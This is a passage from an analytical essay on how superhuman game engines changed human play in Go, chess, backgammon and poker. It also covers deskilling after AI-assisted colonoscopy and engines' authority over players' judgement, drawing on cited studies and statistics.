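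The researchers also struggled to describe what they had taught. They summarised the concept behind the bishop detour as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but admitted that it was not immediately clear what its examples had in common. One grandmaster went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four, and so may have learned the concept without anyone having put it into words.

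### Knowing without being able to explain

Go professionals describe a similar experience. *Article*, a thread that smatovic (2026) started on a computer chess forum, contains excerpts from a feature by Michelle Kim in MIT Technology Review. In the feature, Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University in South Korea, says that top players have not yet deduced the general principles behind AI moves. A leading professional, also named Kim, says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling".

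Players who could not explain what they had learned may still have understood it. Chess masters could not fully explain their own judgement to the programmers of early engines. A player whose intuition works in unfamiliar positions has learned something general. But intuition is hard to teach, and when it conflicts with the engine, a player who cannot explain it can do little except defer.

Nam's claim may also be too sweeping. Nate Morse told Lantz about at least one principle that players learned from engines and can state plainly: for any standard pattern, there is some whole-board situation in which a player should leave it unfinished and move elsewhere. Morse said people had expected to copy the engines' new patterns but instead learned to interrupt and combine the ones they knew. He thinks professional openings now depend less on long memorised sequences and more on principles, with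 exceptions such as the flying knife, which players still get wrong after years of study. He says, though, that he doesn't know well how the very top players use engines.

Morse's way of studying would be a good test of understanding. He predicts that a change to a sequence will gain half a point, checks with KataGo, finds that it loses three, and tries to work out why. KataGo supplies a score and a line of play, so people have to find the explanation themselves. If a player's predictions keep improving in unfamiliar positions, the player has learned more than a list of answers. Players who look at the engine's move first skip the prediction. Morse finds that weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right because KataGo rates it well, and he calls treating Go as an answer sheet the most toxic way to view the game. A reader commenting on *How Go players disempower themselves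 to AI* complains that the engines are less useful for reviewing a game because they are so strong.

### Complicated positions in Go

If players had only memorized answers, their play should have changed most in the opening, where positions recur. Cerioli and colleagues' tension measure also shows a change in the middle game.

When two weak groups of stones both need the same empty area to survive, neither player can settle one group without considering the other, so tension is high. Cerioli and colleagues measured this tension as a single number by treating groups and contested areas as points in a network, with stronger links between neighbours and between points whose forecast ownership changed together. The number is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which indicates how much a disturbance in one place would grow as it spread through the network.

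Tension in professional games began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. The sample includes about 150 games from each four-year period. In the middle game, when tension is highest, professionals since 2016 come close to the engine Leela Zero playing against itself, which keeps slightly more of the board unsettled.

In open computer tournaments, programs play farther from the previous move than professionals do, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Modern professionals have moved slightly the other way on both counts, so they did not reach higher tension by copying the engines' most visible habits. The tension probably reflects how their moves work together, which looks more like a general lesson than remembered answers. But the title of Cerioli and colleagues' paper, which credits AI with the teaching, goes further than their evidence,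 because the rise in tension began well before AlphaGo and engines probably only sped it up.

Professionals have learned to enter complicated positions better than they have learned to handle them. In games that are still close, their error rate climbs through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the rate for tournament engines stays low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people are limited by working memory. People settle their weak groups early to reduce how much they must keep in mind, and an engine doesn't need to.

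Morse offers a different explanation. He thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated better than KataGo in all three games of their match but could not always judge the resulting positions. Shin might foresee two very different positions, one winning by nine points and the other by seven, but be unable to tell which was which. Letting professionals try out variations on a spare board could help to show which explanation is right, because it would relieve their memory without improving their judgement.

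### Practising against a machine

People can also learn by playing against a machine, without studying its analysis. The first commercial chess computers offered little more than an opponent who was always available. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) measured what players learned from these computers by comparing Western Europeans with Soviet players, who got them twelve years later. The study used data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

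Gaessler and Piezunka compared each player's ratings with the same player's earlier ratings, allowing for age and yearly trends. Ratings could show the effect because only Western players had access to the machines, and they met players from the other region often enough in tournaments. Access raised ratings by about 11 points, which lifts a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent without access from 0.50 to about 0.516. The Western advantage appeared after 1977 and faded after 1989. The effect on actual users was probably larger, because the researchers knew only who could have bought a computer, not who used one.

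Some details support the idea that the computers caused the gain. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale benefited. The effect was about a quarter smaller where tournaments were one standard deviation more plentiful, which would make sense if the machines were replacing human opponents. Early chess computers always opened the same way when they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves. Move quality improved more in games with White than in games with Black, though the difference was not statistically significant.

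The players had no computer beside them at tournaments, so this was learning rather than dependence. But they seem to have learned less about exploiting blunders. An opponent's blunder, meaning a move among the worst tenth by centipawn loss, helped players with access to computers less than it helped the others. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because machines don't get tired and so don't make careless human slips. Someone who practises against a machine therefore gets little experience in noticing and punishing them. They suggest that a training program might teach better if it were programmed to blunder occasionally.

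The explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Early computers played like amateurs at best, so they must have made plenty of bad moves too, though perhaps more predictable ones. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, so they may have had less practice against people in general. It is also unclear how far the finding applies today, when players analyse games between people with engines that mark every blunder.

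### Rules of thumb in backgammon and poker

Backgammon players encountered a strong self-taught program long before Go players did. Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s, and it learned by playing against itself. With certain opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, experts used to leave a single piece exposed on a valuable point and hope to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of its two rearmost pieces. Experts analysed the alternatives further and largely adopted the program's choice. Only 15 different rolls can begin a game, so anyone can memorise the best plays. Players need understanding later in the game, when they have to decide whether to risk leaving a piece exposed in a position that no table covers.

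Poker players study with solvers, programs that calculate strategies opponents can hardly exploit. For every hand a player might hold, a solver gives the probabilities of betting, calling or folding, which change with each new set of shared cards. Nobody could memorise all of these, so players look for patterns and turn them into rules, such as making a small bet with almost any hand when the first shared cards favour them.

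Very large bets are an example of a machine's choice that people can reduce to a principle. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount that the program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with aggressive "overbets", which were not then part of top-level play. An overbet is a bet larger than the pot. Suppose the pot is 100, all the cards are out, and a player bets 200. The opponent must pay 200 for a chance to win 300, and so needs to win 40% of the time to break even. If the bettor is bluffing exactly 40% of the time, the opponent gains nothing by either calling or folding. For a pot P and a bet b, the right share of bluffs is

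b / (P + 2b)

In poker, the larger a player's bet, the more weak hands they can profitably include as bluffs alongside their strong ones. When the bet equals the pot, bluffs can make up 33% of the hands they bet. Someone who understands this relationship can work out the share for a bet size they have never studied.

Understanding the formula also means knowing when to ignore it. Lantz points out that perfect play against a drunk tourist is bad poker, because it wins less money than it could. If the tourist never folds, every bluff loses, so a player who understands the solver's frequencies will stop bluffing, while one who has only memorised them will go on bluffing 40% of the time. We couldn't tell from wide use of overbets which kind of player was more common, since people could copy them just because they had seen Libratus win.

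### When the tool is switched off

Medicine provides some evidence about dependence on software, although the software had not surpassed the doctors who used it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and makes the decisions.

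In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

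Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which raises it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But the study had no comparable group of doctors who worked without the software throughout, so it can't rule out some other change between autumn and winter as the cause. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

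If the decline was real, a change of habit seems a more likely cause than a loss of skill. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and the data include 734 examinations with the software, about 39 per doctor, though they may have used it in others. They seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma that quickly. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Doctors used to waiting for the software to mark the screen might search less actively when it is off. If so, their detection rate should recover after a few weeks without it, but the study that reported the decline did not follow them long enough to find out.

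In another letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors were reallocating their skill. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as inspecting blind spots. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is off or wrong, and they recommended regular practice without it. Reallocation should produce gains elsewhere, but the study did not measure how well the doctors inspected blind spots. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. The doctors might therefore still have caught the more dangerous growths, but there were only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate change.

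In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. They also noted that a decline in unaided performance, if real, would distort trials of the software, because comparing it with a weakened control group would exaggerate its benefit. A study by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence against such a decline, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the study as a reassuring signal.

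Nobody has published a comparable test in Go, but professionals conscripted into the South Korean army could provide one. Unlike the soldiers in the earlier study, those who enter now have trained with KataGo for years before they lose most of their access to it. If their opening moves became worse, they might just be forgetting sequences. If their play in unfamiliar middle-game positions fell below the level of professionals before 2016, that would be much stronger evidence that they depended on KataGo.

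## Whether play became more original or more alike

Researchers have reported that Go became more inventive after AlphaGo, and also that it became more uniform, as one might expect when professionals all study with the same engine. Both reports come from careful counts of real games. They seem to contradict each other because people use "original" to mean at least three different things.

Novelty means doing something nobody has done before. Diversity means that a community does many different things and no single choice dominates. Individual style means that a person's choices are recognisably their own. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If a hundred players adopt a move that somebody found last week, their play is novel compared with last year's, but it isn't diverse. A player who has opened every game in the same eccentric way for thirty years has a strong style but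 shows no novelty. If the members of a club chose at random among fifty openings, the club's play would be diverse, but the choices wouldn't show any member's individual style.

### Leaving the record earlier

Shin and colleagues, who scored professional moves back to 1950, measured novelty in the same games. For each game they found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, the last move they examined:

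Novelty Index = 60 − number of the first novel move

If a game's first nine moves match those of an earlier game, but no earlier game follows them with the same tenth move, its index is 50. The sooner a game departs from all earlier games, the higher its index.

The index tends to fall over time even if players are no less creative, because every game adds another sequence to the record and later players have to play more moves before departing from it. Still, the index rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

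Copying could produce such a rise, because a move that a player learned from an engine is still new to the record of human games. To check this, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself to the database, dated just before superhuman engines arrived, so that human games repeating those sequences would look less novel. The rise hardly changed. It also appeared when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. But 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and a professional who tries out variations every day will see many positions that an engine playing itself never reaches. The result with the added games is therefore good evidence against wholesale copying of the engine's usual openings, but weaker evidence against copying in general.

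Shin and colleagues also asked whether the new moves were any good. They fitted a regression to the DQI, their score for the quality of a move. Apart from adjustments for the player and the move number, it was

DQI = constant + 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel

"After" is 1 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the first move that makes a game differ from every earlier game on record, and 0 otherwise. Adding the terms that apply to each kind of move gives its average score relative to non-novel moves played before the engines arrived.

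| | Before engines | After engines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Difference | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before the engines arrived, novel moves were usually worse than moves already on record. Afterwards, novel moves improved almost twice as much as other moves and nearly caught up, but they were still 0.093 points worse. This difference is small but probably real, since calculations from the published standard errors place it 2.7 standard errors below zero even in the least favourable case.

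Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* correctly reported that novel moves contributed more than known moves to the improvement in decision scores after the AI victories. Novel moves had not become better than known ones, though a reader could easily take the report to mean that they had.

The "other" moves in the comparison also include both familiar moves and moves played after a novel one. This is because the regression counts only the first new move in a game as novel, although every later move also belongs to a sequence nobody had played before. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10.

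Each game has only one novel move, so these moves can directly account for very little of the overall improvement. If they make up one move in sixty, their gain of 1.113 points adds about 0.019 to the average, or 3% of the total gain of about 0.606. Departing earlier from previously recorded games might have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement, although they describe AI in their paper's title as improving decisions "by increasing novelty".

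### Fewer patterns in the corners

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by the group that used Leela Zero to score professionals' openings, tracks which standard patterns professionals played from 2003 to 2021. It defines a pattern as the first eight moves in one quarter of the board, with the two players alternating. It covers only the first corner in which a fight took place, because the stones there influence what players should do in the other corners.

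Players quickly stopped using their old favourite patterns after Leela's release in 2017. Four of the five patterns they used most afterwards had previously been rare. The most popular one had almost never appeared in professional play before the release, and its share soon reached 18.7%.

Choi and colleagues measured concentration in two ways. The combined share of the four most popular patterns (CR4) had stayed between 8% and 13% for about fifteen years, and then rose to as much as 37%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the shares:

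HHI = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of pattern concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. If players used N patterns equally often, the HHI would be 1/N, so its reciprocal is the number of equally popular patterns that would give the same concentration. By this measure, the effective number of patterns fell from roughly 200 to 20.

Players still used far more than 20 patterns, but rare ones add almost nothing to the HHI, while a very popular one adds a lot. The pattern that reached 18.7% contributes 0.187², or 0.035, which would be most of the new total if both figures peaked in the same year. Without that pattern, the effective number among the rest would be about 40, still far below 200, so the convergence went well beyond that one pattern.

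Strong players converged on the same patterns more than weak players did. The ten most popular patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those used that year by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues compare these figures with 4.02% and 2.48% for the same patterns in 2003, but that comparison exaggerates the change because they chose the patterns for being popular in 2021. Their choice doesn't exaggerate the difference between strong and weak players in 2021. Before 2017, concentration had been about the same in both groups.

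Choi and colleagues think the strongest players converged more because engines don't explain their choices, and it takes a very good player to see why a pattern works and how to continue from it. Another possibility is that strong players meet better-prepared opponents, who punish an inferior pattern more reliably. The shares are consistent with both explanations.

Some of the lost diversity had little value, because the new patterns came closer to giving both sides equal chances than those they replaced. Players had chosen among many sequences partly because nobody could measure which ones favored one side. After 2017, they also spent less clock time on standard patterns and more on later parts of the game, where preparation helps less.

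The definition may overstate how uniform corner play became. Choi and colleagues dropped sequences in which the colours did not alternate, as happens when one player leaves a corner unfinished and the opponent makes two moves in a row there. About a quarter of the games in their database yielded no pattern. If Morse is right that engines taught players to interrupt patterns, some of the more inventive corner play is probably missing from the data.

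### Four centuries of opening moves

Neither result shows how unusual these changes were in Go's history. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) covered a much longer period, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He counted only the first two moves, one by each player, and treated openings that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the board as the same, which leaves 16,902 possibilities. Players had used 256 of them, and the eight most common accounted for 90% of games.

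Beheim also calculated an effective number, using a different formula:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure gives more weight to rare choices than 1/HHI does, so the two aren't directly comparable. Its value for the whole database is 11.1 openings. Beheim repeatedly drew samples of 100 games from each period so that periods with more games wouldn't look more diverse just because of their size.

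The greatest burst of experiment came long before computers, in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had been standard for generations. Players call the movement *shin fuseki*, or "new openings", and usually trace it to Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen in the autumn of 1933. In *Shinfuseki*, Rapley (2025) used game databases and writing from the time to show that the two built on other players' earlier experiments. He argues that 1933 mattered less for any particular move than for a greater sense of freedom to experiment. In one period before 1945, Beheim's effective number reached 25.7.

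Most of the new openings did not last. Diversity fell steeply after the Second World War, recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, then declined again, with low points in 1996 and 2012. The 2012 low was the lowest in the whole record, and it came four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. So professional Go could become more uniform without superhuman engines.

Beheim connects the long decline in diversity with how players were organised. Diversity was higher when they formed many small communities and lower once travel, international tournaments and the internet had merged these into a few large ones. An odd idea has time to develop in a small, partly isolated group before the best outside player refutes it, whereas one respected opinion can remove a move everywhere if the community is connected. In 1996, for example, the elderly master Go Seigen called the eighth move of a certain opening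 poor. The move had been growing in popularity and had respectable results, but it soon vanished from professional play.

By comparison, the engines had a small effect on the first two moves, and diversity rose moderately. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year. This figure jumped in 2018 and later returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The third, fourth and fifth moves changed in a similar way.

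The yearly difference would also have fallen back if players had switched to a new set of openings in 2018 and kept it, so a return to slow change doesn't mean that they went back to their old ones. Better evidence for a modest effect comes from Beheim's comparison of the first 50 moves of whole games. He counted how many moves he would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one game into another, and used these distances to draw a map of openings. Games after AlphaGo filled in some areas of the map but formed no new clusters. However, the clusters depend mostly on the first three moves, so the map might not show a major change in how players handled the corners.

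The first two moves may have survived because they were already good. Beheim points out that self-taught engines arrived at many of the openings people had settled on. If the engines had arrived at completely different openings, the record might show a break as large as the one in the 1930s.

### How novelty and concentration can rise together

Shin and colleagues found more novelty in the same years in which Choi and colleagues found less diversity. A simplified board with two corners shows how both could happen. Suppose players know ten corner patterns of eight moves each, all equally popular, and by custom finish one corner before starting the other. There are 10 × 10 ways to choose the patterns and 2 ways to choose which corner comes first, so there are 200 possible sequences of sixteen moves. Over the years, players use them all. After that, a game that keeps to the custom can't be novel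 before move 17.

Then players learn two things from engines. Three of the ten patterns are better than the rest, and it is often good to switch corners before a pattern is finished. Say that they may switch after any exchange, meaning one move by each side. Each pattern has four exchanges, and the number of ways to mix four exchanges from one corner with four from the other, keeping each corner's own order, is

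8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

Players can choose from three patterns in each of two corners, and because they now switch corners before finishing a pattern, those choices allow 630 sequences. If two players leave the first corner after two exchanges, the fifth move creates a sequence that appears in no earlier recorded game, even though both patterns are old.

| | Old custom | New practice |
|---|---|---|
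| Effective number of corner patterns | 10 | 3 |
| Possible sequences of sixteen moves | 200 | 630 |
| First novel move | 17 at the earliest | 5 in this game |
| Novelty Index | 43 at most | 55 in this game |
| Different boards after sixteen moves | 100 | 9 |

The Novelty Index and concentration both rise. A count like Beheim's doesn't change if all ten patterns begin with the same two moves.

The effect is far larger on a real board. With four corners, the old custom allows 10⁴ × 4!, or 240,000, sequences of 32 moves. Mixing three patterns freely allows about 5.1 billion. Most of these would be terrible Go, because many exchanges require an immediate answer, but even a tiny fraction would be more than professionals could play.

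Different move orders can produce the same arrangement of stones, and the last row of the table shows that spectators of the new games see nine different boards where they used to see a hundred. A game can therefore be new to a database and still look stale to someone watching. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that he found the endlessly repeated openings tiring and painful to watch, which is compatible with a rising Novelty Index.

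In real games, the order of moves also affects which positions arise. Morse told Lantz that a strong player can start several standard patterns in different places and get the opponent to make choices that are normal in each corner but bad together. A good opponent then has to depart from the pattern, which produces a new position as well as a new order. Calculating both measures on the same games, with different orders of the same stones counted as one, would show how much of the increase in novelty was only reordering.

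### Matching the engine's moves

Another measure of sameness is how often players choose the engine's top move. The best-known figures come from Michelle Kim's feature in MIT Technology Review, reprinted in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026). In 2022 the Korean Baduk League found that Shin Jin-seo's moves matched the engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% among all players. In a game of average length, that difference is about ten of a player's moves.

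These percentages are comparable only between players scored in the same way. For example, the 40% match with KataGo that Shin and colleagues found includes many moves played decades before AlphaGo. Comparing that figure directly with Shin Jin-seo's would suggest that an ordinary professional of the past played more like an engine than Shin Jin-seo does. The 40% is probably higher because it covers only the first 60 moves and because the two groups of researchers set up their engines differently.

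Even masters from long before computers often played the moves an AI would choose. In *AI matching rates*, a discussion on a Go forum, Fairbairn quotes a list of eight such Chinese and Japanese players, with matching rates between 46% and 54%. He had also heard of a rate above 90% for Shin Jin-seo, and guessed that whoever calculated it had counted any of the engine's top few choices as a match. Another contributor found rates of 50% to 80% in professional games and 30% to 50% in his own. He concluded that a 50% rate in one game couldn't distinguish a good amateur from a top professional.

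The old masters played before KataGo existed, so their agreement with it can't come from copying. Many positions have one clearly best move, which strong players and engines both find, and players with a quiet style or long endgames may reach more of these positions. A match rate therefore reflects skill, style and the positions a player happens to reach, as well as any copying. A rise in the match rate over time would be better evidence of copying, if the engine, its settings and the stage of the game were held constant.

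A high match rate also does not show that players have become more alike, because two people who follow an engine faithfully will play different moves if they take it into different positions. According to Kim's feature, many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions. That may be true of some games, but the average match rate over the first 60 moves is 40%, which is far lower, even allowing for the fact that the average includes years before engines. Whole openings hardly ever repeat beyond move 20, so the recurring sequences are more likely to be corner patterns.

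### Whether players can still be told apart

Players and fans often worry more about the loss of individual style than about statistics of diversity. According to Kim's feature, players used to show their personalities in the first 50 moves. Lee Sedol made provocative moves that invited chaos, and Ke Jie was known for agile, imaginative ones. Today much of that individuality has moved to the middle game, where there are too many possibilities to memorise. The feature describes Shin Jin-seo as combative, despite his resemblance to an engine.

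Measuring style has proved difficult in Go. *PGD* (2022), which presents a large dataset of professional games, contrasts Lee Changho, a steady player who tended to overtake opponents at the last moment, with Gu Li, who took every opportunity to fight. Fans recognise such differences easily, but according to the paper, attempts to model style by computer had not been very successful. In an earlier attempt, *On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus* (2012), three strong players rated well-known professionals from 1 to 10 on four aspects of style, and the researchers tried to predict the ratings from patterns in the professionals' moves. They found that the era in which someone played strongly influenced these patterns, so a program that seems to identify a player's personal style might only be detecting the era.

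For *Mixture of Masters* (2026), researchers made ten copies of a chess-playing language model and trained each further on the games of a different grandmaster. They then tested the models on games held back from training. For nine of the ten grandmasters, the model trained on that player's games assigned that player's moves a higher probability than any other model did. The advantage was largest in the opening but persisted to the endgame, so the models had learned more than each grandmaster's favourite openings.

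The differences were small for any single move. Averaged over the ten grandmasters, a model predicted 48.3% of its own grandmaster's moves, while the other nine models predicted 46.6% of the same moves. The gap is less than one move in a forty-move game. This may mean that strong players mostly agree, or that these models were too crude to capture style, since they sometimes attempted illegal moves. Over a thousand games, however, the small differences are enough to identify a player.

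The same researchers surveyed 50 people, mostly from the teams at a university chess tournament in Bologna in September 2025. Eighty percent agreed that people can recognise professionals by their moves. Asked what makes a player recognisable, 88% chose a tendency to attack or defend and 60% chose favourite openings. A few objected that today's top players are so versatile that they are extremely hard to tell apart.

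None of this work compares style before and after engines. A fair test in Go would be to train a program to tell apart, say, fifty players from 2010 to 2015, do the same with fifty recent players, and score the opening and middle game separately. If Kim's account is right, the program should be worse at telling the recent players apart in the opening and about as good in the middle game.

### Escaping preparation in chess

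Chess openings became more varied over most of their recorded history. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) describes how White's first move changed over five centuries. In most of the earliest games, White began by moving the king's pawn two squares. Later players added other first moves and spread their choices more evenly among them.

Unlike human players, AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first moves as it trained. It began by giving all 20 legal first moves the same probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs, equivalent to choosing among about seven or eight equally likely moves. An engine that improves by playing itself stops trying moves that do worse, while people kept discovering that moves they had neglected were playable.

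Amateurs who consult an engine may also narrow their choices. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 players on Lichess, where anyone can have an engine analyse a finished game. They compared the diversity of openings on the site in the 15 days before and after each of 42 software updates. After the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned "analysis", diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.19 after the other 18, and did not clearly change around 100 randomly chosen dates.

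Riedl and Bogert conclude that engine feedback reduces diversity. The evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The main estimate only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.043), though it is larger and clearer with 30-day windows. An update that mentions analysis doesn't necessarily lead anyone to analyse more games. The updates also came about 22 days apart on average, so the period after one often overlapped with the period before the next. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that players were just dropping bad openings.

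Their data on individuals suggest how the narrowing might happen. Players who had used more engine analysis were more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games, and the tendency was stronger among better players. A player who keeps repeating an opening is easier to recognise, so individual styles could, in this limited sense, become more distinct while the community becomes less diverse.

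Repetition has a drawback at the elite level because opponents have engines too. According to TechSpot, grandmasters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, and both players know that the line leads to an equal position if neither makes a mistake. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical study of such lines "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move. Players who learn this way do well while their opponents follow the memorized line, but may not know what to do when their opponents leave it.

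Some players have abandoned prepared lines by taking up formats with random starting positions. Others play ordinary chess but deliberately choose slightly inferior moves that their opponents are unlikely to have studied. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez, a very old opening, with a move that engines had long rated as flawed. Grandmaster Peter Leko, commentating, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out his replies during the game, and he lost. In the same tournament, Hikaru Nakamura chose a weaker, less studied branch of a common opening, but he drew.

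Two games can't show how well this works on average, but the reasoning is sound. When every opponent has memorised the best line, playing it brings no advantage, and a move that is weaker by a fraction of a pawn may be the better choice if it makes fifteen moves of an opponent's preparation useless. Peter Doggers, author of a history of chess, told Bloomberg that about five years earlier players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening, and that they were now trying to surprise their opponents.

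Engines make surprising moves safer to play, because players can check at home that a strange move isn't too bad. But once a move has appeared in a major tournament, every future opponent can use an engine to find the best reply the same evening, so players who rely on surprise need a steady supply of new ideas.

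## Who has the last word on what is good

A chess player who checks a strange move with an engine at home before using it in a tournament is letting the engine decide whether the move is good. Having the accepted last word on such questions is authority over judgement, and chess players have handed nearly all of it to engines. People still hold authority over ends, which is the power to decide an activity's rules and goals and which questions are worth pursuing.

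A move is only good relative to a goal, so an engine's top move may not be the right one for the player. Suppose a player must win the last round to take first prize, and the engine's top move leads to a certain draw. The player is right to avoid that move, even though the engine has evaluated it correctly. People also decide the rules of the game. If a federation shortened the games or changed the starting position, programmers would adapt the engines to the new rules.

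### What commentators say about engines

The fullest evidence on authority in chess comes from Anicker. He followed the professional game for about ten years, and for the last three he systematically collected forum discussions, interviews, videos, and talks by grandmasters and developers. He also assembled transcripts of live commentary from five world championships and six Candidates Tournaments between 2013 and 2024, totaling about 271 hours and 2.2 million words. The 2013 material covers 14 hours. For the other events, he picked four or five videos each at random, or 24 to 30 hours per event. He could not get world championship transcripts for 2016 and 2017, which is an awkward gap because self-taught engines reached chess at the end of 2017.

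Anicker explored the transcripts with word sketches, which list the words that most often accompany a keyword in a given grammatical role. He then read the key passages in context. These are the verbs he reports with "engine" or "computer" as the subject:

| Verb | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| says | 158 |
| shows | 25 |
| suggests | 18 |
| thinks | 17 |
| likes | 16 |
| wants | 8 |
| believes | 6 |

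He takes this as clear evidence that commentators attribute mental states to engines. The counts are weaker evidence than that, because people also say that a clock "says" noon without supposing that it has opinions. Verbs that do ascribe a state of mind (thinks, likes, wants, believes) occur 47 times, about once every six hours of talk. Anicker also found this way of speaking throughout the period, so it can't show when engines gained authority.

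Commentators also used two rarer phrases to praise moves that the engine had not approved, calling them good "practically speaking" (24 times) or "from a human point of view" (5 times). Adding such a phrase concedes that the move is not objectively good, and that the engine's evaluation is the objective standard. These are only 29 cases in 271 hours, interpreted by one researcher, but the interpretation fits the way chess players now use the word "accuracy". According to Anicker, they did not use the concept until a few years ago, and it now means closeness to the engine's preferred moves.

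Researchers defer to engines too. Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo's forecasts to measure tension and called the program their "evaluative oracle". They checked its forecasts against Leela Zero's, which guards against the quirks of a single program. But both engines learned by playing against themselves, so they might share a blind spot.

### Weak and strong agents

Anicker explains the change with a theory that he developed with Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski in *The Matrix of AI Agency* (2024). They argue that agency is a social status that others grant to a system, not an inherent quality of it. A weak agent is something that people naturally describe as having aims. Early chess computers qualified because the easiest way to play against one was to suppose that it wanted checkmate and had a plan for getting it. A strong agent can also decide whose contributions count and who is competent.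 In art, for example, critics, collectors and established artists decide what counts as art and who counts as an artist.

By this standard, Deep Blue's victory in 1997 did not make engines strong agents. Grandmasters could still use their intuition to improve on a hand-coded engine's analysis, so a grandmaster and an engine together had more authority than an engine alone. Anicker calls the years from 1997 to the arrival of self-taught engines a phase of asymmetric complementarity, in which the machine was stronger overall but people still had something to add. He dates people's loss of authority to self-taught engines because these were better even at intuitive judgement and long-term planning, which left people with nothing to add.

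While commentating in 2024, a former challenger for the world chess title said that about ten years earlier, with an ordinary laptop and a grandmaster's knowledge, they would have faced a supercomputer without fear. They now doubted that a person with a supercomputer was any more useful than the supercomputer alone. Vincent Keymer, then one of the top twenty players, said in 2023 that human players can no longer correct engines.

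Anicker's date is reasonable for when grandmasters could no longer correct engines, but they were letting engines overrule them before then. Wilkenfeld, in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed Judit Polgár, who became a grandmaster at 15 and later played for the world championship. She said that by the early 2000s anyone who didn't consult an engine would fall behind. She struggled with this because the engine often showed that her ideas were creative but not necessarily good. The engines of that time were hand-coded. Players probably gave way in stages, first in tactical positions, where nobody could outcalculate a machine, and last in quiet positions, where self-taught engines removed their remaining reasons to disagree.

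The objection that an engine is only a measuring instrument is partly right, since a stopwatch also settles who ran fastest and nobody calls it an agent. But a stopwatch measures something that has already been decided, while an engine's evaluation is an estimate that next year's version may reverse. People accept the estimate because, as Anicker notes, anyone who doubts it can play against the engine and find out. He gives Stockfish's rating in April 2025 as 3642, against a human record of 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. By the Elo formula, a gap of 760 points would give Carlsen about one point from 80 games, though this is only a rough guide because engines are rated on games against other engines.

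### The bar beside the board

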